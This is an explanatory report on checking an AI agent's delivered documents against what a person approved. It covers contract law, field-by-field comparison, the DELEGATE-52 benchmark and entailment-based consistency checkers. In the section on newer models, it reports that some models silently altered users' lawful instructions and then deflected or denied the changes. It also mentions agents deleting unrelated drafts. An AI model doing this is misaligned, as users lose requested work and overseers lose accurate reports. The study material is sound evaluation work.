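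Comparing documents can miss a complete failure to deliver the goods. *Fraud, Letters of Credit, and the UCC* (Flint, 2019) describes a New York buyer who ordered bristles from a seller in India. The documents complied strictly with the letter of credit, but the buyer alleged that the seller had shipped rubbish. The court allowed the buyer's case against payment to proceed because the bank had allegedly heard about the fraud before paying. Without such a warning, a bank that checked only the documents would have paid. Similarly, the printer's invoice could match the manager's order exactly even if every cover lacked the logo.

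The rule also causes many rejections. According to the introduction reprinted in ICC's *UCP 600* (2015), surveys indicated that banks were rejecting about 70% of documents on first presentation when work on the revision began in 2003. Some of those documents contained serious errors, so the figure is not a false alarm rate. But critics cited in the ICC guidance papers suspected that banks paid when the buyer wanted the goods and relied on discrepancies when the buyer didn't. The falling price in *Voest-Alpine* shows why a buyer might refuse to waive a trivial error.

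Copying the bank's rule as a simple text comparison would still be a mistake. The guidance papers quote two specialists who say that checking paper documents sometimes requires judgment and can't be reduced to a computer algorithm. Even in the "mashine" example, the checker has to recognise what the writer meant.

### Work that must satisfy the customer

Some contracts make payment depend on the customer's satisfaction. Open Casebook's *Performance and Breach* reproduces *Morin v. Baystone* (1983), a dispute about the aluminium walls of a General Motors factory. The contract gave the owner's representative the final decision on "artistic effect" and required the new walls to match the finish of the existing ones. The finish seemed uneven from a sharp angle in bright sunlight. General Motors rejected the walls, and the main contractor refused to pay the remaining $23,000 to Morin, the company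 that had installed them.

The appeals court upheld a verdict for Morin. Judge Posner, writing for the court, explained that when work involves commercial quality, usefulness or mechanical function, which other people can judge, courts normally ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. When it involves personal taste, they ask only whether the customer is honestly dissatisfied. A steel plant's manager can't reject pig iron because the pieces aren't pretty. But someone who commissions a portrait may reject it if they honestly dislike it, even if a jury of art experts likes it.

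The walls were part of an ordinary factory, and the contract specified unpainted metal, which usually has an uneven finish. The reference to artistic effect came from a general-purpose form. Posner therefore doubted that the parties had meant to leave Morin's payment to one person's taste. He also reasoned that Morin would probably have charged more to accept that risk. If the parties had clearly agreed to such an arrangement, however, even an unreasonable rejection would have been valid.

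The same distinction is useful for artifacts. A reasonable reader can judge whether a programme's text is large enough to read, but whether its cover looks elegant is mostly for the manager to decide. The reasonable-client test in the *Remote Labor Index* suits a floor plan better than a portrait. An automated check can flag a blurred image or a clash with the sponsor's specified colours, but it shouldn't mark an unusual cover as satisfactory just because most people would like it.

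In a set of Restatement illustrations, a contract makes payment for repairs depend on an architect's satisfaction and certificate. The architect's honest refusal to certify the work is valid even if other experts disagree, but the repairer can still claim payment if the architect admits to being satisfied, fails to inspect the work properly, or makes a gross mistake about the facts. An agent could apply similar checks when a user rejects a draft, without questioning the user's taste. If the user opened last week's version or complained about a photograph that isn't in the current one, the agent should point this out before redesigning the cover.

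## Comparing the agreed and delivered versions field by field

A bank examining documents looks for conflicting data and tolerates other differences in wording. A program can do much the same if it first splits the approved and delivered versions into *fields*, separate pieces of information such as the quantity, price and brand of paper.

The method has four steps. A *parser*, a program that reads text in a known format and sorts it into labelled parts, turns each version into fields. The program then aligns the two sets, so that it compares the approved price with the delivered price wherever each appears. Next it compares each pair using a rule suited to that type of information. Finally it combines the results into a score or a verdict. For the manager's order, the first three steps might give this:

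| Field | Approved | Delivered | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 500 | 500 | Same number | Match |
| Price | At most $1,200 | $1,180 | Within the limit | Match |
| Paper | Brand A | Brand B | Same brand | Conflict |
| Cover | Sponsor's logo | No logo | Logo present | Missing |
| Speakers | The manager's list | One name differs | Same names, any order | Conflict |
| Renewal | Nothing stated | Every year | No unapproved terms | Extra |

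Someone has to choose a rule for when each field counts as a match. Under a "same specification" rule for paper, brand B would match, but whether that rule is right depends on why the manager asked for brand A. The program also has to check the delivered version for new fields, because it would miss the added renewal term if it checked only the approved fields.

Lists are harder to align than single values. If the printer sorts the speakers by surname, a program that compares them by position will report nearly all of them as wrong. Matching by name fixes this, but a misspelt name can then look like one missing speaker and one unexpected one.

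The program also needs to put values into a standard form before it compares them. Otherwise it would treat a gap of 12 points and a gap of one sixth of an inch as different, although they are the same size. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents that edit Word documents, converts measurements to standard units and treats Word's "undefined" setting as no setting at all. It scores the requested changes separately from the rest of the document, which passes only if the test finds no differences in the content it checks. A correct edit therefore can't make up for damage to another page.

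### Why similar text can be wrong

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. In Laban and colleagues' recipe, changing "200 g" of butter to "800 g" takes one edit and would ruin the dish. The harmless change to "0.2 kg" takes four edits, and moving the butter to the bottom of the list, which is also harmless, can take more than 20. Any limit on edit distance that allowed the harmless changes would therefore also allow the ruinous one.

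*Embedding similarity* is more tolerant of rewording. A model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar content similar vectors. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Two recipes that differ only in the amount of butter are about the same dish, so their similarity is likely to be very close to 1. Embeddings therefore work well for finding a related document among thousands but poorly for detecting one wrong number.

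*WordEval* (2026), another test of Word editing, reports that comparing visible text and screenshots also misses some failures. For instance, a heading number that an agent typed by hand looks the same as an automatic one until someone inserts a new section.

### The DELEGATE-52 experiment

In April 2026, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published DELEGATE-52, a large test built around field comparison. It covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and textile patterns. Each of its 310 work environments has a real document, several editing tasks and some related files that the model should ignore. The documents are fairly short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tested 19 models.

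Scoring an edit normally requires an expert to write the correct result. The researchers avoided this by using edits that a model can reverse. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it then merges the files back into their original order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. In symbols,

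t = M(s; x→) and ŝ = M(t; x←)

where s is the original document, M is the model, x→ and x← are the forward and reverse instructions, t is the edited document and ŝ is the reconstruction. Each forward or reverse edit counts as one interaction. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, starting each one from the previous reconstruction. The *reconstruction score* after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝₖ/₂)

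where ŝₖ/₂ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity from 0 to 1. RS@20 therefore compares the document after ten round trips with the very first version.

A parser and comparison rules written for each domain compute the similarity score. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the rest of the recipe for 20%. To test the parsers, the researchers deleted parts of documents and checked that the score fell far enough. Deleting one block in four had to lower the score by at least a quarter. They also read the lowest-scoring results to see whether the model or the parser was at fault, and they corrected parsers that lowered the score for harmless differences such as extra spaces.

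The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25% of document content on average after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain where most models were ready for delegated work. Models generally did better on code and repetitive records than on ordinary prose.

Stronger models also made errors that are harder to see. For weak models such as GPT-4o, missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss. For the two Claude 4.6 models, it accounted for only 22% to 27%, and the rest came from content that was present but wrong. A quick check of a document's length might reveal missing content but would usually miss incorrect content.

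In a smaller experiment across five domains, GPT-5.4 did much worse on longer documents. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. All four models compared with and without tools to run code and edit files did worse with them. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with the tools and 71.5% without.

A high reconstruction score doesn't prove that the model did what the user asked, because a half-finished edit is easier to undo. The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. In 93.8% of them, the editing model had attempted at least part of the instruction, but in 16.7% it had attempted only part. A low score is also hard to interpret, since the damage may have happened during the reverse edit, which few real users would request.

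The researchers later responded to public discussion of their results in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a diagnostic stress test, not a measure of task success, user satisfaction or a model's overall ability. The notes report a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 interactions, and under 1% for Python. They also say that the study used a simplified set of tools with little human oversight, while many commercial systems add checks and task-specific software. That is a fair caveat, but Microsoft, which sells such systems, gives no figures for how much these additions help.

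### Parsers compared with a model judge

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose measure could replace them. They rescored 9,851 reconstructed documents from the main experiment, spread across all the domains and the range of scores. The measures they used were edit distance, word overlap, several kinds of embedding, and two model judges, which rated from 0 to 100 how closely the two versions agreed in meaning.

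Some of these cases were easy, because a document that has lost half its text will score badly on any measure. The researchers also looked at a harder group of about 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original's. They compared the measures using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank all the documents in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

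GPT-5.4, used as a judge, was the best of the general measures. Its correlation with the parsers was 0.634 on the full sample and 0.474 on the hard cases. Squared, these correlations mean it captured about 40% of the variation in rankings overall but only 22% on the hard cases. ROUGE-L, a simple measure of word overlap, reached 0.624 on the full sample, so GPT-5.4 was noticeably better only on the hard cases.

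Edit distance and word overlap gave low scores to documents with harmless changes, which would cause false alarms. Embeddings and model judges would cause false acceptances instead, because they gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

These correlations measure agreement with the parsers' scores, which will sometimes be wrong. A judge that rated 800 g of butter as a disaster would score lower if the parser counted it as one small error among many. The results are good evidence that a general similarity rating can't replace a detailed comparison, but weaker evidence that the parsers' scores reflect what a user would care about.

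Another objection to the judge was that using GPT-5.4 throughout, at $4 to $5 per 1,000 documents, would have roughly doubled the cost of the experiment. The cost matters much less to the manager, who would pay about half a cent to check one order.

### Evidence from newer models

Model scores on DELEGATE-52 rose quickly from one generation to the next. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%. Models released since then may well preserve documents better.

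*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) found that AI models sometimes weaken or alter an instruction without saying so. The study tested 15 models on 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 made such changes in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, including Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%.

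In these changes, the model replaced the user's decision with its own, whereas the damage in DELEGATE-52 came mostly from models trying to follow the instruction and failing. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models over 65 of the changes, they admitted substituting their own judgment in 75.4% of cases. In another 20.0%, they deflected, denied the edit or kept their caveats. Asking the agent whether it changed anything is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the two versions.

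A field comparison would easily catch a payment deadline that moved from 30 days to 45, but it would probably miss a change from "must" to "should" unless the parser recorded how strongly each clause binds the parties.

### How errors add up

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still be likely to make one during a long task. If each step has a chance p of introducing a material error, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

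1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per step, this gives 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, over 20 steps.

Real errors are not independent. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if the score dropped by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows how many runs had at least one critical failure.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Share of all loss due to critical failures |
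|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 26.6% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 40.4% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 42.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |

If GPT-5.4 had faced an independent 13.9% risk in every round trip, about 78% of its runs would have failed by the end, but only 55.2% did. Some documents and tasks are probably harder than others, so the failures are concentrated among them. The experiment also repeated some tasks, and repeating a task does less harm than starting a new one. GPT-5.4 scored about 87% when it performed the same edit and its reverse ten times, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. The 18% figure is therefore a rough guide, and it may be too high for an agent that keeps failing on the same few documents.

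Most of the damage came in a few large drops, so someone who inspects every fifth version could easily see four good ones and miss the step that ruined the document. The loss continued beyond 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4's score had fallen to 58.7% after 100, although the decline was slower by then.

Checking each version only against the one before it can miss small changes that add up. Suppose a check allows the quantity to change by 2% at each step, and an agent cuts the manager's order by that much 20 times. Every step passes, but the order falls from 500 copies to 334. The check must compare the final artifact with the original approval, updated only with changes the person has agreed to. This resembles the EU rule that adds successive contract changes together. Comparing neighbouring versions is still useful for finding the step that caused an error and for stopping the agent before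 it sends a faulty file to the printer.

### Weights and what they leave out

A weighted score can be high even when the result is useless. Suppose a recipe has ten equally important ingredients, and the only error is 800 g of butter. If the parser gives no credit for the butter, the ingredients score 0.9. With DELEGATE-52's weights, the total is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96

The recipe scores 96% even though nobody would want to eat the result. Averaging causes this error, and changing the weights would only cause similar errors elsewhere. The recipe would still score 90% if only the ingredients counted. The legal objection to dividing the cost of defects by the price applies here too.

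*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a test of agents that edit office files, reports a strict pass or fail alongside each score. On the first four of its 50 easy tasks, the coding agent Codex scored 90 out of 100 but failed every time. An automated check of an order could likewise test the most important fields separately, so that a wrong quantity or a missing logo stops the delivery whatever the overall score. The person who approved the order is the best judge of which fields matter most. A developer who fixes the weights in advance applies the same priorities to every user, but a cook with a nut allergy, for example, may care more about a recipe's ingredients than its steps.

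Fields also depend on one another. If a researcher corrects a result from a 12% improvement to 2%, a later sentence that calls it "a large improvement" has to change too. A program that checks that everything else stayed the same would pass the outdated sentence and flag a correct update as a departure. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether AI editors carry such corrections through scientific manuscripts, and the best system missed roughly 30% of the difficult cases. Listing the dependencies in advance would help, but someone would have to find them.

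Each new type of document needs its own parser and rules. *DocOps* (2026), another document-editing test, notes that people must review both the instructions and the files by hand, which makes such tests laborious to extend. AI can do some of the work, and Laban and colleagues used Claude models to help write their parsers. A parser written by a model can still overlook a field, and the comparison will then miss any change to it.

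The method works best when there is one right answer. DELEGATE-52 excludes requests such as "make this recipe more appealing", because many results would satisfy the user and no instruction could reliably reverse them. Pictures are difficult for a similar reason. In a trial with six photographs, the researchers had to compare structure, colours and pixels instead of fields. The best image models scored only 28% to 30% after 20 interactions. Some of that loss may be harmless, since thousands of pixels can change and the picture can still show what the user wanted.

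Comparing two documents also misses side effects such as the manager's deleted drafts. When DELEGATE-52 gave models tools, it restored the unrelated files after every interaction, so damaging one would not have lowered a model's score. Listing the files in the manager's folder before and after the job would show that the drafts were gone, but only if the check had access to that folder and made the first list before the agent started.

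## Checking consistency with entailment models

Suppose the manager approves "a one-off order" and the printer's form contains the term "we will print next year's edition unless you cancel by March". A field comparison would miss the conflict if its parser had no field for renewal, but a program that compares the meanings of the two texts might catch it. Such programs usually use *natural language inference* (NLI), which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

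### Scoring a pair of texts

An NLI model takes a *premise*, which it treats as true, and a *hypothesis* to test against it. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. If the premise is "The agent bought 500 programmes for $1,180", then "The agent bought programmes" should score high on entailment and "The agent bought 300 programmes" high on contradiction. "The programmes have a glossy cover" should score high on neutral, because the premise neither supports it nor rules it out.

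Models learn these labels from examples. To create the Stanford dataset SNLI, crowd workers read a photograph's caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*). According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), datasets like this usually treat the caption as a complete description of the scene. An approval is far from a complete description of a delivery, so a model that has learned this convention may report a contradiction where the manager left a detail open.

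### From sentence scores to a document score

Early NLI models worked on single sentences and did badly on whole documents. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) gave an NLI model a news article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the article. The model assigned entailment a probability of 0.91. Comparing the texts sentence by sentence made the unsupported sentence obvious.

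The simplest version of their method needs no further training, so they call it zero-shot. It computes

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of summary sentences. For each summary sentence, the method keeps the highest score that any source sentence gives it, and then it averages those scores. The article in their example has four sentences:

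| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third summary sentence, it would be 0.985.

Taking the highest score makes sense because one supporting sentence is enough. It fails when the support is spread over two sentences, for example when one gives the price per copy and another the number of copies. Splitting the source into blocks of two sentences helps, and in the SummaC tests it worked slightly better than using single sentences.

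### Newer checkers

AlignScore, published in 2023, kept the same basic design but used a model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each claim sentence against every chunk, and averages each sentence's best score (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*).

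*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) instead improved the training data. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim depended on two separate sentences, then wrote versions that left out one of those sentences. A model trained on these pairs has to check every fact, because a document that looks almost the same may no longer support the claim. The trained model nearly matched GPT-4's accuracy at less than a 400th of the cost.

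Researchers now compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, covers 11 datasets, one more than the original benchmark. The usual measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepts every claim scores 50%.

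| Checker | Year | Balanced accuracy | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 2021 | 67.9% | 10 |
| AlignScore | 2023 | 70.4% | 10 |
| MiniCheck, best version | 2024 | 74.7% | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, a general language model | 2025 | 77.6% | 11 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 79.5% | 11 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 79.5% | 11 |

The Qwen figure comes from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the last two come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Nimble is a "decision model", which answers a closed question with a probability and writes no text. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, sends questions about each part of a claim to two decision models. If they don't both confidently accept it, the system also sends questions to a general language model. The two systems are effectively tied, since the 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5% to 80.5%.

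Five years of work have therefore added about 12 percentage points, and the best checkers still make many mistakes. On average across the datasets, GauntletScore wrongly rejects 18.1% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 22.8% of unsupported ones.

The average also doesn't show which error a checker tends to make. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested the decision model Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims. Their balanced accuracy was nearly the same, at 73.3% and 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14.1%. Astra cost 187 times as much as Jev, but the difference was less than a cent per claim, so a manager worried about hidden contract terms would probably pay it.

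### Why the comparison has to run both ways

Entailment is directional, so checking a delivery takes two passes. The first uses the delivery as the premise and each approved term as a hypothesis. If the delivery doesn't entail "the sponsor's logo is on the cover", the agent has left the logo out or replaced it with something else. This pass finds omissions and substitutions but misses additions such as the renewal clause, as does a field comparison limited to the approved fields.

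The second pass uses the approval as the premise and each statement in the delivery as a hypothesis. Anything the approval doesn't entail is an addition or a conflict. The table shows the labels a good model would probably give in the manager's case. An NLI model takes only text as input, so a person or another program would first have to describe the printed cover and turn the agent's action log into sentences.

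| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | There are 500 copies | Entailment | No difference |
| Delivery | The paper is brand A | Contradiction | Depends on why the manager chose it |
| Delivery | The sponsor's logo is on the cover | Neutral or contradiction | Yes |
| Approval | The text is in 10-point type | Neutral | No |
| Approval | The timetable is on page 3 | Neutral | No |
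| Approval | Late payments carry 1.5% interest a month | Neutral | Perhaps |
| Approval | The order renews every year | Neutral | Yes |
| Approval | The agent deleted a folder of old drafts | Neutral | Yes |

The first pass works fairly well. Every approved term should be true of the delivery, so any label other than entailment deserves attention. The logo term would be labeled a contradiction if the description says that the cover has no logo, or neutral if it just doesn't mention one, but either label would stop the delivery.

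In the second pass, nearly everything is labelled neutral, because the manager's one-sentence approval neither requires nor rules out most of a programme's details. This includes both the typeface and the yearly renewal.

### Materiality within the neutral class

An NLI label indicates whether one text follows from another, but not how much a difference between them matters. This does little harm with contradictions, because they concern terms the person mentioned and there are usually few of them. A check can show the manager every contradiction, but it can't do that with hundreds of neutral details.

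Many checkers avoid the problem by merging two of the labels, but both ways of doing so fail here. MiniCheck merges neutral with contradiction and calls both "unsupported". This suits a news summary, which shouldn't add anything to the article, but for a printed programme it would, like exact matching, flag details the person never specified. The other way is to merge neutral with entailment and stop only contradictions, much as banks look for conflicts between documents under a letter of credit. That would let through harmless details such as the margins and typeface, but also the renewal clause and the deleted drafts.

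A third option is to ask the model directly about importance. Do Rosario and Atef instructed both of their systems to mark a claim as unsupported if any "materially important" part was missing, contradicted or embellished. The instruction is sensible, but it leaves the model to decide what is material, and the definition of entailment doesn't help with that.

Adding explicit limits to the approval record turns some neutral results into contradictions. The renewal clause, for example, contradicts the rule "the agent may not agree to recurring charges". A rule such as "the agent may not delete existing files" works the same way. Someone has to think of these rules in advance, but they can be written once and reused for every order. The check can also run in reverse, testing whether the printer's form entails a worrying statement, such as "the customer must pay again next year". Researchers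 have tested fixed statements of this kind on real contracts.

### Fixed questions about contracts

Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 non-disclosure agreements for *ContractNLI* and wrote 17 hypotheses that a reviewer might want to check, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination". For each contract, annotators marked each hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned, and picked out the passages that supported their answer. The contracts averaged about 2,250 tokens, and 86% were too long for standard BERT, an early language model that reads at most 512 tokens at once.

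The researchers' model, built on a larger version of BERT, gave the right label 87.5% of the time. Always choosing the most common label for each hypothesis was right 67.4% of the time. The model was much worse at identifying contradictions, with an F1 score of 0.36 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for entailment. F1 combines the share of contradictions the model found with the share of its reported contradictions that were right. The best variant scored 0.41 on contradictions. Contradictions were rare in the data, so the model had few to learn from.

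The model had difficulty partly because it had to find the right passage. In a simpler test with only two labels, entailment and contradiction, giving the model the relevant passages raised its F1 for contradictions from 0.49 to 0.62.

Exceptions caused the most striking errors. A contract might forbid the recipient to share information with anyone "except its employees", so the words before the exception suggest the wrong answer about employees. Where such an exception appeared in the same passage, accuracy (averaged over the common and the rare label) was 66%, compared with 84% without one. Where it appeared elsewhere in the contract, accuracy was 45%, compared with 85%. These figures come from a development set of 61 contracts, so the second drop is based on few examples. Even so, it suggests that a model might misread the printer's form, which could easily say on page one that the order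 covers a single event "except as provided in clause 14".

Current language models can process far longer texts than BERT and would probably do better, but *LegalBench* (2023), a popular later version of the test, can't show by how much. It gives the model a short excerpt, and the model only has to judge whether the excerpt supports the statement. Excerpts that contradict the statement and excerpts about something else both count as not supporting it. A high score would therefore not prove that a model can find a clause in a full contract or tell whether the contract contradicts a statement or just doesn't address it.

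### Shortcuts in the training data

NLI models can score well by learning patterns that happen to go with each label, such as shared vocabulary. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives the example of "The judge and the president advised the scientist", which does not entail "The scientist advised the judge" even though it contains every word of that sentence. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) explains that HANS, a test from 2019, consists of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words, word sequences or grammatical units.

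The weakness persists in small models. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a small BERT model scored 84.6% on ordinary test pairs but 52.4% on HANS, where guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. On the HANS pairs with shared words but no entailment, it was right only 9.5% of the time. A training method that discounts shortcuts raised that figure to 54.3%, though results varied a lot between runs. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model from 2025, scored 52.3% on HANS. Neither result is strong evidence about the largest models, but developers often choose small ones for checks that run thousands of times a day. Such a check might accept "the customer indemnifies the printer" when the manager had approved the reverse.

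A classifier can also guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Proebsting and Poliak trained classifiers that never saw the premise, and these got 72% of SNLI labels right, with three labels to choose from. Crowd workers often wrote a false sentence by adding "nobody" or by saying that someone was sleeping. The researchers then had three language models write versions of the dataset, and the classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on those. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in hypotheses meant to be false. This matters more as developers train checkers on model-written text.

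Careful filtering can remove some of these clues. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents a dataset about Southeast Asian culture and tests how well word overlap alone predicts its labels. The word-overlap rule scored 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on the hardest filtered part. A developer can run a similar test on a finished checker by replacing the approval with a blank text. If the verdicts hardly change, the checker isn't comparing the two texts.

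### Negation

Negative words are among the strongest clues for predicting contradiction. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model given only the hypothesis associated "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction. A checker that learned the same association could wrongly flag "the order does not include delivery" even when the manager had agreed to exactly that.

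General language models tend to make the opposite mistake and overlook the negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then repeated them with "not" added. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, including about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The error was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. These rates are probably too high for ordinary contract language, because such negated questions are unusual. The study also tested question answering rather than labelling pairs.

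Two other studies also found problems with negation. Most models tested in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) were nearly perfect on positive prompts, and all were significantly worse on negated ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which is closer to NLI, reports very different accuracy on identical content depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word "not". A check could therefore treat "non-refundable" and "not refundable" differently. Developers can easily test for this by rewording a few terms and seeing whether the verdict changes.

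### Numbers and names

Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore could be extremely sensitive to how a number is written. In one example, the source text included the statement that some mountains reach about 2,000 ft. The claim that their typical elevation is "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. Changing the name "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze", however, lowered the score only from 0.99 to 0.97, so AlignScore would probably also miss the wrong speaker's name in the programme.

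Wang and colleagues improved both results by training on altered examples, in which "100" could become "one hundred" (still correct) or "101" (wrong). Their model gave "2000 ft" a score of 0.86 and "Mari Louze" 0.44.

The problem remained in November 2026. GauntletScore has a separate rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On the benchmark, the rule correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. The benchmark has far more supported claims, and each figure is just under 0.5% of its group, so the rule was about as likely to reject a supported claim as an unsupported one. For an order with a stated quantity and price, comparing fields is more reliable than either approach.

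### Long documents and single errors

Longer sources still lower accuracy, though much less than they did for the models of 2021. With sources of under 200 words, the two decision models inside GauntletScore each scored about 80% on their own. With sources of 800 words or more, they scored between 74% and 75%, and the full system scored 77%. The longer sources come from a different mix of datasets, so length may not explain the whole gap. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a benchmark with unusually long sources and found that leading detectors still had ample room to improve. An approval is usually short, so source length mostly affects the first pass, where the premise might be a 40-page report.

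Long deliveries also make averages misleading. If 19 sentences in a report score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, SummaC's formula gives 0.93, and the report passes at any ordinary threshold, even though the low-scoring sentence could be the renewal clause. Using the lowest score instead would catch that sentence, but the lowest score is often the model's worst mistake, and in SummaC's tests using it reduced balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%.

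Hobbs and Hinson reported a similar trade-off in 2026. On a dataset of full news articles paired with multi-sentence summaries, most of them correct, a decision model that checked each summary as a whole caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore, which also checks the parts separately, caught 33. Most of the errors that only GauntletScore caught were single wrong details, such as a wrong time or quantity or two sides swapped. However, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of supported Wikipedia claims, against 88% for the same decision model, and many of the claims it wrongly rejected were fair paraphrases. MiniCheck's developers had found no consistent benefit from splitting claims into separate facts, perhaps because most of their claims were already single sentences.

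False alarms add up quickly when every part has to pass. Suppose an order has ten terms, the agent has met them all, and the checker accepts each correct term with a probability of 81.9%, GauntletScore's average. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass is

0.819¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

The check would stop 86% of perfect deliveries. Terms like "500 copies" are easier to check than most benchmark claims, so the real figure should be lower, but the checker would have to accept about 99% of correct terms to pass nine in ten perfect deliveries. Showing the manager which term failed, and the sentence it was checked against, is more useful than rejecting the delivery automatically. Some newer checkers, such as *FaithLens* (2025), also explain each verdict.

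### When people disagree about the label

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, but people often disagree about whether one text supports another. Four of the six datasets in the SummaC benchmark report annotator agreement, with kappa scores from 0.53 to 0.80. For another dataset, crowd workers agreed so little that its creators labelled the data themselves. Laban and colleagues also cite earlier work that needed as many as eight annotators per summary to get reliable labels.

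The datasets have different rules for resolving these disagreements. In one, a summary is labeled consistent only if all three annotators gave it the top score, while in another the label follows the majority. A summary that two annotators accept and one doubts could therefore be labeled inconsistent in the first dataset and consistent in the second.

People seem to disagree more about entailment than about contradiction. When Proebsting and Poliak reviewed 300 SNLI pairs, they agreed with 96% of the contradiction labels and 87% of the entailment labels. People tend to differ over how much a reader may assume. For example, "printed on recycled stock" entails "the cover is recycled" for someone who assumes that "printed" includes the cover, but not for a stricter reader.

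This makes a single threshold hard to justify. A score of 0.6 might mean that the model is uncertain about a clear case, or that human readers would disagree about the case too. The right threshold also varies with the material, and SummaC uses a separate one for each dataset. A developer could set two thresholds, accepting outputs that score above the higher one, rejecting those below the lower one and sending the rest to a person.

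That only works if uncertain scores are more likely to be wrong. Do Rosario and Atef tested this by passing the claims on which Jev was least confident to GPT-6 Astra. On their small sample, passing on the same share of claims at random worked about as well. Agreement between different models looks more promising. When both of GauntletScore's decision models confidently accepted a claim, the verdict was right 98.7% of the time, whereas accepting every claim in the benchmark would have been right 78% of the time. But this settled only a fifth of the claims, and the rest needed a slower, more expensive model.

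## Asking a language model to judge the departure

An entailment model gives the renewal clause and the page margins the same label, because the manager's approval mentions neither. A model judge can also assess which of the two matters. It doesn't need a separate parser for each type of document, and it can read a log of the agent's actions as well as the finished programme. But its answer depends heavily on the material it is given and how the developer words the question.

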